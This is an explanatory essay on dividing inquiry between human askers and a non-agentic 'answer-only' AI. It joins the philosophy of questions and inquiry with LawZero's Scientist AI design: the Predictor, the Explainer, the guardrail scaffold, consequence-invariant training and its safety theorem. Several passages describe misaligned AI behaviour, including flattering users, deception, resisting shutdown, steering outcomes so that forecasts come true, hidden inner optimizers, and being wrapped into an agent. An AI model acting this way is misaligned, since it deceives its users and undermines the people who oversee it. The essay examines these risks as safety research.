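# Dividing inquiry between people who ask and AI that only answers

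## What does it mean to hold a question?

Inquiry is the activity of trying to answer a question. Some AI safety researchers propose dividing it between people, who would hold the questions, and an advanced AI system, which would only answer them. The system would form beliefs about the world but would be non-agentic, meaning that it would have no goals of its own and would not choose its outputs for their effects on the world. A prominent example is Scientist AI, a design from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit LawZero. The proposal is attractive because a system without goals would have no motive to deceive anyone or resist shutdown. It is less clear whether inquiry can be divided this way, partly because "holding a question" can mean several things.

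Suppose a biologist wants to know which of three genes, A, B or C, drives a disease. She asks an answer-only system, which returns answers or probabilities in reply to queries and does nothing else. The system gives gene A a probability of 70 percent, gene B 20 percent and gene C 10 percent, and she orders an experiment on gene A. The question seems to be hers, but it is unclear in what sense she holds it if her supervisor gave it to her, or if she cares little about the disease and took the three genes from a list the same system drew up the day before.

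### Questions and their answers

Philosophers of language distinguish a question from the sentence that expresses it. "Who came to the party?" is an interrogative sentence, and the question is its content, much as a proposition is the content of a declarative sentence. Unlike a proposition, a question is neither true nor false, but it has answers, and the standard account defines it by them. In 1958 the logician Charles Hamblin postulated that an answer is a statement, and that the possible answers to a question are mutually exclusive and together exhaust the possibilities. The philosopher Jane Friedman starts from the same two postulates in *Question-Directed Attitudes* (2013).

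Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, developed this idea into what semanticists call the partition theory. Let L be the set of all the ways the world might be. A question Q divides L into cells, and two conditions hold:

- The cells together cover L (∪Q = L), so the question has an answer whatever the facts are.
- Any two different cells A and B have no possibility in common (A ∩ B = ∅), so only one complete answer is true.

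Take "Who came to the party?" and suppose that Ann and Ben were the only possible guests. The question then has four cells.

| | Ben came | Ben stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann came** | both came | only Ann came |
| **Ann stayed away** | only Ben came | nobody came |

A complete answer picks out one cell, for instance "Ann came and Ben did not." "Ann came" alone is a partial answer, because it rules out the bottom row but leaves open which of the two upper cells is true. Dekker, Aloni and Butler (2006), in their introduction to *Questions in Dynamic Semantics*, use the same diagram for two people who may or may not be in Copenhagen. Each additional person doubles the number of cells, so a party with ten possible guests has 1,024.

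One question can also entail another. In an example from *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically* (Shan and ten Cate, 2002), "Who is going to the party?" entails "Is John going to the party?" because any complete answer to the first question settles the second. The second is a subquestion of the first, meaning that its answer gives part of the answer to the first.

The value of a partial answer depends on what the asker needs it for. Dekker and colleagues imagine a traveller at a junction who knows that exactly one of four roads leads to a Thai restaurant. If she hears "northeast or southwest", she can rule out half the possible answers but still doesn't know which road to take.

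The biologist's question has three cells if exactly one of the genes drives the disease, and eight if any combination of them might, including none. Her wording allows both readings, and the choice between them affects the answer she gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* discusses a parallel case, "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" On its three-answer reading, the question presupposes that Jones lives in one of those countries. "None of them" rejects the presupposition, and most theorists do not count it as an answer. Likewise, a system that spreads its probability over the biologist's three cells will produce figures that add up to 100 percent even if the disease is driven by gene D, which is not among the three she asked about.

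The reason behind a question can matter as much as its possible answers. In another of Dekker and colleagues' examples, a shopper choosing between red and green apples asks whether the red ones taste better, unaware that all the apples are fake. The question may still have a literally true answer, since one kind of fake apple might taste worse than the other, but she needs to know that the apples are fake. To tell her that, the person answering has to think about why she asked. Dekker and colleagues also separate the question posed, an act in a conversation, from the question faced, the one that concerns the asker. Someone may ask whether Judy is in Paris only because he is looking for John, who always follows her. An AI that only answers receives the question posed and has to infer the question faced in order to take it into account.

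The partition theory has known limits with conditional questions such as "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the reply "Ann isn't coming" dismisses the issue without resolving it in the way the asker intended, and a simple partition cannot represent that difference. In inquisitive semantics, a newer framework, any information that resolves the issue counts as an answer, and answers can overlap. The older model works well enough for questions like the biologist's, which have a short list of rival hypotheses.

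### Believing and wondering

A biologist may be 70 percent confident that gene A drives a disease. Her confidence is a doxastic attitude, a state of mind about whether something is true, as are belief and disbelief. She may also wonder which gene drives the disease, which is different from having any particular degree of confidence. Jane Friedman calls wondering, curiosity, investigation, inquiry and suspended judgment "interrogative attitudes", and argues that their contents are questions rather than propositions.

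Part of Friedman's evidence is grammatical. Alice can wonder whether the bus is running on time, but she cannot, in the ordinary sense of the word, wonder that the bus is running on time. "Believe" takes "that" but not "whether", and "know" takes both. Friedman does not rest her case on grammar. People are also curious about dogs, which are not questions, and Alice can have beliefs about who robbed the bank, but nobody concludes from this that belief takes questions as its contents.

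A stronger argument is that people can hold a question without being able to think of all its possible answers. Jane Friedman (2024), in *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, gives the example "What is the earth's core made of?", whose possible answers include every substance there is. Someone who lacks the concept of sulfur cannot have any attitude toward the proposition that the core is made of sulfur, but she can still suspend judgment about what the core is made of. Grasping the question gives her a template, "the earth's core is made of x", without a list of things to put in for x. Friedman uses the example to argue that an attitude toward a question is not a bundle of attitudes toward its possible answers, though that view looks plausible for yes-or-no questions, which have only two. She applies most of this reasoning to wondering and curiosity as well.

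The argument counts against the simplest kind of reduction, but Friedman allows that there are others. Michal Masny's *Friedman on suspended judgment* (2020) defends the rival approach, on which suspending judgment involves a higher-order attitude toward a proposition, roughly a belief about one's own state of mind. The earth's-core case supports the proposal to divide inquiry, because it shows that a person can hold a question without knowing the possible answers. The biologist can wonder what causes the disease while having no concept of the molecule responsible. But someone or something else will then have to supply the possible answers.

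A person can also have a question in mind without asking it. She can fully understand "What time does the lecture start?" and have no interest in the answer. She can also understand the question when she already knows that the lecture starts at noon, though it would be odd for her to keep wondering about it. Jane Friedman therefore counts understanding as a question-directed state but reserves "interrogative" for states that resemble asking, which typically involve a feeling of not knowing the answer and an interest in it. Given this distinction, a machine could represent a question well enough to answer it without wondering about anything.

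### From belief to inquiry

Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, has mostly been about when a belief is justified and when it amounts to knowledge. The philosopher Christopher Hookway called this focus on belief the "doxastic paradigm". Over roughly the past decade, a growing number of epistemologists have reacted against it and begun to study the whole process of inquiry. This shift is called the zetetic turn, from the Greek for seeking. Falbo, in *The Zetetic*, traces its origins to the ancient sceptics and the American pragmatists.

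A case from Jane Friedman's *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020) drives much of the recent debate. Friedman imagines spending an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. During that hour she could learn many other things by observing the street around her or making inferences she has not yet made. A familiar norm of belief permits her to believe whatever she has excellent evidence for. But a norm of inquiry requires her to take the necessary means to answering her question, which include ignoring nearly everything except the windows, so it forbids her from forming many of the beliefs that the first norm permits.

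Friedman prefers to resolve the puzzle by treating all epistemic norms as norms of inquiry. Many find that too strong, and Falbo collects the objections. One is that a sleeper woken by a loud bang forms a reasonable belief without having inquired into anything. Another is that a hungry student who wants to solve a logic problem perhaps ought to eat a sandwich, but this is not epistemic advice. David Thorstad instead argues that the two norms can coexist because one evaluates beliefs and the other evaluates inquiries. On either view, believing well does not guarantee inquiring well. An answer-only system is an attempt to build a machine that excels at believing and to leave the rest of inquiry to people.

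### Is wondering enough?

On one influential view, a person need only be in the right state of mind to be inquiring. Jane Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, compares a detective who picks up items at a crime scene with a trash collector who picks up the same items. Their aims differ, so only the detective is inquiring into who committed the crime. Friedman describes someone who is inquiring as having the question on her "research agenda". It can stay there while she does nothing about it, just as people stay curious about things they are not currently looking into.

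On the interrogative attitude account of inquiry, one inquires into a question just in case one has an interrogative attitude toward it. Pautz (2015), in comments on a talk by Jane Friedman, quotes her as holding this view and points out that it requires no further mental or bodily action. *Intentions and Inquiry* (Daniel Friedman, 2024) splits the account into two claims. Exhaustivity is the claim that every attitude definitive of inquiry is an interrogative attitude. Sufficiency is the claim that anyone who has such an attitude toward a question is inquiring into it.

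If Sufficiency is true, people can easily keep their share of a divided inquiry. The biologist is inquiring as soon as she wonders which gene is responsible, and she keeps inquiring even if the machine does all the work.

Daniel Friedman rejects both claims. He argues against Sufficiency with the example of a daydreamer who muses about the charges of subatomic particles but has no plan to learn anything about them. Classing her with a particle physicist who works on the topic would ignore a distinction that matters when people decide whom to consult and whom to fund. And if inquirers ought to take the necessary steps toward answering their questions, counting her as an inquirer would make her irrational many times a day. He argues against Exhaustivity with the example of a disenchanted scientist who feels no curiosity about her assigned problem but runs the experiments anyway, meaning to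 solve it, and so is surely inquiring. He replaces curiosity with an intention to answer the question.

Others object for different reasons. Smith (2020), in *Simply Finding Answers*, defines inquiry by its aim of answering a question, without reference to the inquirer's attitudes. Guilielmo (2024), in *Inquiry, Questions, and Actions*, agrees that inquiry requires questioning attitudes but argues that it also requires action. His example is a police detective who lies on the sofa all day watching soap operas while his partner phones with news of the case; nobody would say that this detective is inquiring.

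The daydreamer and the detective on the sofa are weaker objections to Jane Friedman's view than they first appear. She says explicitly that she means a state of mind and not an activity, so the dispute is partly about which of the two to call "inquiry". The disenchanted scientist is a harder case. Friedman might answer that the scientist does have the question on her research agenda, since she aims to resolve it, but then having a question depends on that aim and no longer requires curiosity.

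### Wanting, choosing and directing

The disenchanted scientist directs the search for an answer to a question that she did not choose and does not care about. Choosing a question, caring about it, and directing the search for its answer usually go together, and people might mean any of the three by "holding a question."

Wanting the answer comes closest to what Jane Friedman describes. People can do much of the work of an inquiry without wanting the answer. In *Group Inquiry*, Habgood-Coote imagines a volunteer who sorts pictures of galaxies for a scientific project because she likes free computer games, and who does not care what the astronomers find out. A patient may also badly want to know what causes her illness but contribute nothing to finding out.

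Choosing the question means deciding what an inquiry is about. The astronomers did that for the galaxy project, and a supervisor or a funding agency may have done it for the biologist. The choice also determines which answers the inquiry can return. For example, whoever decides that exactly one of three genes must be responsible has limited the inquiry to three possible answers.

Directing the search means deciding what to look at, what to ignore, which partial answers to pursue and when to stop. Guilielmo gives questioning attitudes two roles, starting an inquiry and guiding the actions within it, and directing the search belongs to the second. The biologist directs the search when she looks at the figures of 70, 20 and 10 percent and decides whether to test gene A, ask about a gene she had left out, or stop. If she instead keeps asking the system which experiment to run next, and runs it,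 until she has an answer, she may still want the answer and may have chosen the question, but she has handed much of the direction of the search to the system.

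## How would an answer-only AI be built?

If the biologist lets a system tell her which gene to look at and which experiment to run, she has to trust that it is not choosing its answers to serve a purpose of its own. The usual way of training AI makes such a purpose hard to rule out. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, and because people write with goals in mind, a model that imitates their writing may also imitate their goals. Developers then reward the model for answers that human evaluators like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both steps can produce "implicit agency", goal-directed behavior that no designer specified. Flattering the user is a mild form. Deception and resistance to shutdown would be more serious, and they could arise from almost any goal, because a system can't pursue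 its goal once it is switched off.

A system with no goals would have no reason to steer the people it answers, though it could still know a great deal about how to do so. Bengio and colleagues want a system that predicts what agents will do without being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events, much as a psychologist can predict that a lie will work without telling it. If the machine has no goals, people have to supply any that an inquiry needs, which is why inquiry is divided between them.

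### From oracles to Scientist AI

The idea of an AI that only answers questions is older than today's chatbots. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote about such "oracles" in 2012, as did Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke in 2017. An oracle can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. If its goal were long-run accuracy, for example, it could do well by making the world easier to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (February 2025), compares these proposals with a newer design called Scientist AI. Researchers working on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed, whereas Bengio's group wants to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences at all. Scientist AI has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those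 theories to estimate how probable an answer is. LawZero's researchers published an overview of the design in March 2026 and a formal version in July.

The March overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, breaks agency into three components, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
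- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that simply learns to fit its data does not, but it acquires a preference if its designers give one class double weight.
- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

Scientist AI's designers aim to make it as intelligent as possible while limiting its affordances (what it can do in the world) and its goal-directedness. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one of these three would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI, and say they restrict two for redundancy. The system's only action is to output a probability. Each query has a single correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so the system should have no room to pick the answer with the most useful effects.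 It also keeps no memory between queries.

Such a system could not want an answer or choose a question for reasons of its own. It might still direct a search, though, since a procedure with no wishes can determine what people look at next.

### From raw text to an answer

The July 2026 design has three stages: preparing the data, predicting, and deciding what to release.

The preparation stage, which LawZero calls contextualization, rewrites sources to attribute each claim to whoever made it. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Whether the claim is true becomes a latent variable, which nobody has observed and the system has to infer. Most text enters the data as a "communication act" of this kind. Only direct measurements, the results of executed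 computations and proven statements count as factual observations.

The rewriting is meant to stop the system from confusing what people say with what is true. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine that someone floods the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained to continue ordinary text would become more likely to repeat the claim, while a model trained on the rewritten data would learn more about the people who make it. Users of the second model can ask whether a statement is true as well as whether someone would say it.

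In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability of a statement y in a context x. The estimate is written Q(y | x), and its target is a Bayesian posterior:

Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is the dataset of n records, P₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data, and Pₙ is the posterior, the probabilities after taking the data into account. The posterior averages the predictions of all the available theories, giving more weight to those that explain the data well and have short descriptions. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues note that ten extra bits of description make a theory about a thousand times less probable under the prior. Averaging also guards against overconfidence. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that a drug is dangerous, the average still gives the danger some probability.

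The July paper calls an answer "honest" if it reflects this posterior without regard to the effects of giving it. An honest answer can still be wrong, for example if the data are poor.

No computer can average over every theory, so a second model, the Explainer, helps the Predictor. The Explainer generates a few intermediate statements relevant to the query. The Predictor then estimates how probable they are and what they imply for y, and averages over the possibilities. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a proof sketch, which can make a mathematician more confident in a conjecture than intuition alone would. When the evidence includes somebody's claim, the Explainer must include "this claim is true" among the statements for the Predictor to assess.

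The scaffold carries out the third stage. It is ordinary program code that sends queries to the Predictor and determines what happens to the results, including whether to release an answer.

### One query through the system

Suppose the biologist puts her question to a finished version of this system. (The numbers below are invented, except those from LawZero.) She cannot enter "Which gene drives the disease?", because the Predictor accepts only statements that are true or false. She or the scaffold has to turn each possible answer into a separate query. In the first query, the statement y is "Gene A drives the disease", and the context x includes her assumption that exactly one of genes A, B and C is responsible.

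The dataset contains a record that a research group reported in 2024 that mice without gene A stay healthy. The Explainer therefore proposes the statement z, "Mice without gene A stay healthy." The Predictor considers the group fairly reliable and gives z a probability of 0.8. It gives y a probability of 0.8 if z is true and 0.3 if z is false. Averaging over the two cases yields

Q(y | x) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

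A real run could average over several sets of such statements, and the system could show them to the biologist as an explanation.

Before releasing the figure of 70 percent, the scaffold applies a guardrail. The designers have described a harmful event H in advance. The Predictor estimates the probability p of H if the scaffold releases the answer and if it does not. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set amount. Telling the biologist about gene A hardly changes the log-odds of H, so she gets her answer.

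LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example with the opposite result. A user asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it will, but also a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns a symbol meaning "no prediction". If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 percent, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42 (an increase of about 3.7 in log-odds). The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding one is risky need a separate analysis.

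The biologist's other two queries return 20 and 10 percent. If she leaves her assumption out of x, the three figures might instead be 56, 16 and 8 percent. She could infer from the missing 20 percent that something other than these genes may be responsible, but she could not identify it from the figures alone.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

The Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers, since the guardrail depends on those forecasts. LawZero therefore needs to keep the forecasts from turning into preferences. Its solution is consequence-invariant training, which never rewards, penalizes or selects a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have.

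The developers fix the dataset before a training run begins and score the Predictor only on how closely it matches the posterior. If its answers later have visible effects, the developers may record those effects in a larger dataset for a future run, but they may not use them to choose between versions of the current Predictor. They therefore cannot reward a system for pleasing its users. They also cannot deploy several versions and keep the one whose forecasts turn out best, because a forecaster can improve its record by making its forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on the Brazilian team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

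The July paper also states the requirement mathematically. If we swap possible futures that the prior treats as equally probable with one another, leaving the past unchanged, consequence-invariant training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way.

One of the paper's examples shows that the symmetry prevents some kinds of steering but not others. A point takes random steps left or right along a number line, and the Predictor's published forecasts can influence the odds of each step. Left and right are mirror images, so an invariant Predictor must match any pull toward +5 with an equal pull toward −5. It therefore cannot draw the point to +5 from both sides. But it could draw the point to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

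Bengio and colleagues impose this condition on the training process, not on every Predictor, because a randomly initialized network would almost certainly violate it. They concede that the requirement is strong and hard to check from a system's behavior. They leave to future work exactly how the practical rule relates to the mathematical one.

### What the safety theorem covers

A training process that never rewards dangerous behavior might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The main theorem of the July paper limits the probability of this. In simplified notation,

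P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The theorem groups Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

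The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that a suitable C exists. Most of the work is in arguing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors, and that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where harm occurs only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

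They call this figure illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence, but the figure depends heavily on that assumption. A Predictor with a single blind spot, for example about how people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, so such Predictors could be far more common than the calculation suggests. The design requires training to include questions about harm, which should penalize such a blind spot. The paper's appendix also acknowledges that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors barely affect the loss. In practice, nobody can compute C or R directly. Experiments could show that R is too large, but they could not by themselves certify that it is small.

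The theorem also uses a narrow definition of danger. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. These odds are calculated from the ideal posterior, so a Predictor can count as safe and still cause harm if the data contain no evidence of the hazard. The argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, queries designed to trick the system, or interactions between several Predictors.

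Even if the Predictor only answers, someone could use it inside an agent, so whether the whole system is answer-only depends on the scaffold around it. A scaffold could query the Predictor about what a capable agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, feed back the result and repeat. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe this loop as a way a user might turn Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident. LawZero is also exploring agents itself. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), it describes agentic extensions as a direction of its current research.

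### What exists so far

The July paper specifies a system but does not report on a trained one. It lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. It assumes that the Predictor will approach the posterior given enough computing power. It also assumes that the Predictor will learn to judge whether claims are true in areas where its data consist mostly of people's claims, and it proposes experiments to test this.

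Some of the methods needed to build an answer-only AI have worked on a small scale. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues pointed to neural networks that generate causal theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Researchers had tried these methods only in particular domains, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to write out. Bengio and colleagues also proposed two plans to pursue in parallel. The quicker plan was to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, and the slower one was to train a new system from scratch so that it wouldn't inherit the habits of a model that had learned to imitate people.

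Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was underway and that they were evaluating each component at increasing scales. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero has secured C$300 million from the two countries' governments. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and the system will first be used to monitor other AI systems. Such a guardrail depends much less on dividing inquiry than scientific research does, because the action under review largely determines what to ask.

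### Where new questions would come from

Research needs someone or something to think of the questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that the estimator, their name for the Predictor, cannot do this on its own. It lacks the means to generate hypotheses, interrogate explanations, or "come up with insightful questions and identify meaningless ones."

The proposed solution is to add a generator, a separate model that suggests hypotheses and lines of reasoning. The generator does not have to be neutral. It may even produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them and must approve anything the generator proposes before it takes effect. In computer science, a weak but trustworthy verifier can similarly check a proof from a powerful but untrusted prover, which lets it benefit from the prover's ability without relying on the prover's honesty.

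This kind of check suits hypotheses better than questions. The estimator can assign a probability to "Gene D drives the disease" but not to a question. It can only estimate the probability of statements about the question, such as that it rests on a false presupposition or that pursuing it would cause harm. Even if both are unlikely to be true, the question may still be a waste of the biologist's time.

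The July paper gives the Explainer a narrower job than the generator had in March. The Explainer proposes statements that help with a query somebody has already entered. Any agency needed for creative thought belongs to the scaffold, which may call on other, untrusted models. If the biologist has never thought of gene D, one of those models might suggest it. The Predictor could then estimate how likely gene D is to be responsible, but the suggestion would have come from a model that the safety theorem doesn't cover.

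## Can a system have beliefs without having questions?

Scientist AI would get its suggestions from one model and its probabilities from another. That arrangement makes sense only if a system can work out how probable something is without pursuing a question of its own. Some philosophers think believing and inquiring are too closely connected for that. A separate argument, from AI safety, is that a machine would need goals to answer hard questions.

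### Learning without looking

On her way to work, a woman notices that a shop has closed down. She has excellent evidence for this and believes it, though she had never wondered about the shop.

Probabilities can arise in much the same way. Suppose a drawer holds two coins, a fair one and one with heads on both sides. Someone takes out a coin at random and tosses it three times, and it lands heads every time. A two-headed coin always does this, while a fair coin does it one time in eight, so the probability that the coin has two heads is

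1 / (1 + 1/8) = 8/9

or about 89 percent. The prior (an even chance of either coin) and the three tosses fix this figure. It is the same whether the person doing the sum has bet on the result or has no interest in coins.

Bengio and colleagues make the same claim about the Predictor. A query determines which probability the system reports but does not change its value. If the Predictor reports a probability that differs from the posterior, the cause should be too little computing power, not a preference for some other answer.

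The philosopher Thomas Kelly draws a similar distinction within human thinking. In his example, which appears in Jane Friedman's *Inquiry in Epistemology*, a chapter of *A Companion to Epistemology* (2025), a man hears a strange noise behind him, turns around and sees a cat. Kelly holds that the man's reason for turning around is instrumental, because it comes from his goal of finding out what made the noise. Once he sees the cat, the evidence makes it rational for him to believe that the cat made the noise, whatever his goals are. If Kelly is right, it seems that a machine could form beliefs from evidence that people gather to answer their questions.

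### Belief as the closing of a question

Jane Friedman discusses Kelly's example to challenge the distinction he draws. She argues that belief and suspended judgment are themselves zetetic attitudes, meaning that to have one is, in part, to take a position in an inquiry.

Her argument, which builds on her *Inquiry and Belief* (2019), starts with three versions of Inspector Morse, the fictional Oxford detective. Somebody has shot a doctor. The ordinary Morse has no idea who did it. A guilty Morse shot her himself and pretends to investigate to avoid suspicion. A deceived Morse is innocent but is convinced he did it, because an old enemy planted false memories. All three visit the scene and question witnesses, but only the ordinary Morse is inquiring into who killed the doctor. As with the detective and the trash collector, the difference lies in their minds, since only the ordinary Morse wonders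 who did it.

Friedman then asks why readers assume that the deceived Morse isn't wondering, when the story describes only his beliefs. She answers that a rational person would not combine the two attitudes. "I killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed her" makes little sense. She concludes that nobody ought to have an interrogative attitude toward a question while believing a complete answer to it.

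Her explanation is that wondering about a question involves treating it as open, which amounts to suspending judgment on it. Believing an answer involves treating the question as closed, so believing that the cat made the noise partly consists in having closed the question of what made it. On this view, turning around and forming the belief are both steps in the same inquiry, and it is hard to see why only one of them should be judged by the standards of rational belief.

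Critics have attacked the norm and the explanation separately. Wooram Lee's *Belief and Settledness* (2023) distinguishes beliefs a person has in mind from those she holds in the background, and argues that neither kind supports a principle linking belief and inquiry that is both plausible and normative. For example, a woman who has a background belief that her keys are in her bag, and even knows it, but can't recall it, may sensibly wonder where they are. In *Friedman on suspended judgment*, Masny doubts that a third attitude, suspended judgment, is needed to explain the clash between knowing and wondering. It would also be irrational to intend to run a marathon in under an hour while knowing that the world record is about two hours, and nobody explains that by adding suspended judgment.

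Even if Jane Friedman is right about people, her account does not show that a system needs questions in order to assign probabilities, because her claim covers only belief, disbelief and suspended judgment. She also allows that someone may believe something without ever having investigated it, since her claim is about the believer's current relation to a question, not how the belief arose.

Degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences, don't close a question the way belief does, however high they are. In *Inquiry and Belief*, Friedman imagines four tosses of a fair coin whose results nobody has seen. The probability of four heads is 1/16, so a well-informed person is almost 94 percent confident that at least one toss came up tails. That person can still coherently wonder whether all four came up heads. Adding more tosses raises the person's confidence without making the curiosity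 irrational. Friedman suggests that this holds even for an infinite series of tosses, where the probability of at least one tail is 1.

The Predictor returns only probabilities, so it fits what Friedman calls being "at rest", which means having credences in the answers to a question without inquiring into it. An estimate of 50 percent does not mean that the system has suspended judgment. Friedman argues that someone with no interest in a question is in a "null state" rather than suspending judgment, because they neither believe any of its answers nor keep it open.

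So on her view the Predictor might have no beliefs and still do its job. Something else would then have to close the question. If the system gives gene A a probability of 97 percent, the biologist may decide that's good enough and stop looking. A programmer could also add a rule to the scaffold that treats any answer with a probability above 99 percent as settled and cancels further checks. Without involving the biologist, that rule would do much of what belief does in human inquiry.

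### Does a good answer require goals?

Jane Friedman's argument is about the nature of belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, was more concerned with what a good answer requires. His *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) responds to people who proposed a superintelligent "Oracle AI" that would have no goals and would only answer questions.

Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would need goals to decide how to think. Almost none of the ways to arrange the contents of a computer's memory would yield superintelligent answers, so some powerful process has to find the few that do. A goal of answering questions therefore gives rise to subgoals. The AI has to plan what to learn, acquire that information, choose efficient strategies, pick an answer out of all possible responses and, as he imagined it, rewrite its own code until it is intelligent enough to answer well.

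He thinks people miss this because answering often feels effortless. Someone who says "7:30" when a friend asks the time is not aware of wanting anything. But she relies on a complicated brain, a watch she earned the money to buy, and the skill of turning her head, which she learned as a baby.

The watch example also suggests a reply, which is that a device can be heavily optimized to give good answers without seeking them. The watchmaker took great trouble to make the watch accurate, but the watch is not trying to find out the time. LawZero intends its consequence-invariant training to produce a Predictor of this kind.

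Bengio and colleagues consider the worry that even a goal of accurate prediction would lead to subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. They reply that a Predictor's training does not reward it for influencing the world, including which data its developers collect next. The Predictor also has no memory between queries, which makes it harder for it to follow a plan that spans several of them.

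This deals better with some of Yudkowsky's subgoals than with others. A Predictor with fixed data and fixed code has no occasion to gather information or improve itself. But it may still need a strategy, because the Explainer has to choose a few relevant statements from an enormous number, and on a hard query a poor choice could ruin the answer. Bengio and colleagues want to train the Explainer in this skill so that it proposes useful statements without planning to. They acknowledge that training might also produce an "inner optimizer", a goal-seeking process that nobody designed, hidden in the network. They argue that a dangerous one would be very rare, but they do not claim to have ruled it out.

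The design also limits what the system can find out. If the existing data support a probability of 70 percent for gene A, more computation can bring the Predictor's estimate closer to 70 percent, but only new evidence can change the 70 percent itself. Someone has to want that evidence enough to run the experiment. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds for the inquiry as a whole, even if it doesn't apply to the Predictor. He did not rule out an oracle, but he thought that building one that behaved as people imagined was a large and difficult problem in its own right.

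### Intending to answer

Yudkowsky was willing to let people quibble about the word "goal" so long as they admitted that the optimization has to be there. But the word matters if the question is whether the machine is inquiring. Daniel Friedman offers an account of the kind of goal an inquirer has. At the center of it is a question-directed intention, which has this form:

S intends to answer a question Q by forming a settled attitude A toward a proposition p that is a complete answer to Q.

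Someone with a settled attitude is committed to the truth of the answer and relies on it in later thought and action. Belief, knowledge and certainty are settled attitudes, but hunches and middling credences are not. The intention also specifies which of these attitudes will end the inquiry. Friedman discusses a surgeon who knows from the file that she has to remove her patient's left kidney, but checks the chart once more before operating. He thinks the surgeon is asking the same question again, this time intending to become certain.

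Two claims make up the core of the account:

- **Intention-Sufficiency:** Someone who acts on a question-directed intention is inquiring into the question for as long as she keeps the intention and it guides her. She need not be working on the question at every moment, so a physicist is still inquiring during her lunch break.
- **Intention-Exhaustivity:** The attitudes that define inquiry are question-directed intentions, either alone or paired with interrogative attitudes such as curiosity.

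The disenchanted scientist is Daniel Friedman's main evidence that an intention to answer a question can be enough to make an activity inquiry. He stipulates that she has no interrogative attitude of any kind, so only her intention can explain why her experiments count as inquiry. He also uses intention to explain why the guilty Morse isn't really inquiring. This Morse intends to look like an inquirer while covering up his crime, so if he came close to decisive evidence against himself, he would hide it, whereas a real inquirer would collect it.

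Someone who intends an end, and believes she can reach it only by intending a certain means, is irrational unless she also intends the means. Friedman uses this principle to explain why inquirers ought to take the steps their questions require. The principle also gives another reason to expect Yudkowsky's subgoals, because a rational system with a question-directed intention would be under pressure to acquire whatever information it lacked. Whether an answer-only system has such an intention therefore matters for safety as well as for the definition of inquiry.

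The account does not restrict intentions to human beings. Friedman understands intentions in terms of what they do, and says that people may grasp their content only tacitly. A machine might then have an intention without being able to report it. But as Masny points out in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, people commonly ascribe intentions to robots and mechanical devices that, for all anyone knows, lack them.

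A calculator program asked for the square root of 2 might start with a guess of 1 and repeatedly average its guess with 2 divided by that guess. This gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, and the program stops when the guess hardly changes. It works toward an answer, but it has only one method and would not look for another if that method failed. It is natural to say that the user intends to find the square root and the program carries out her intention.

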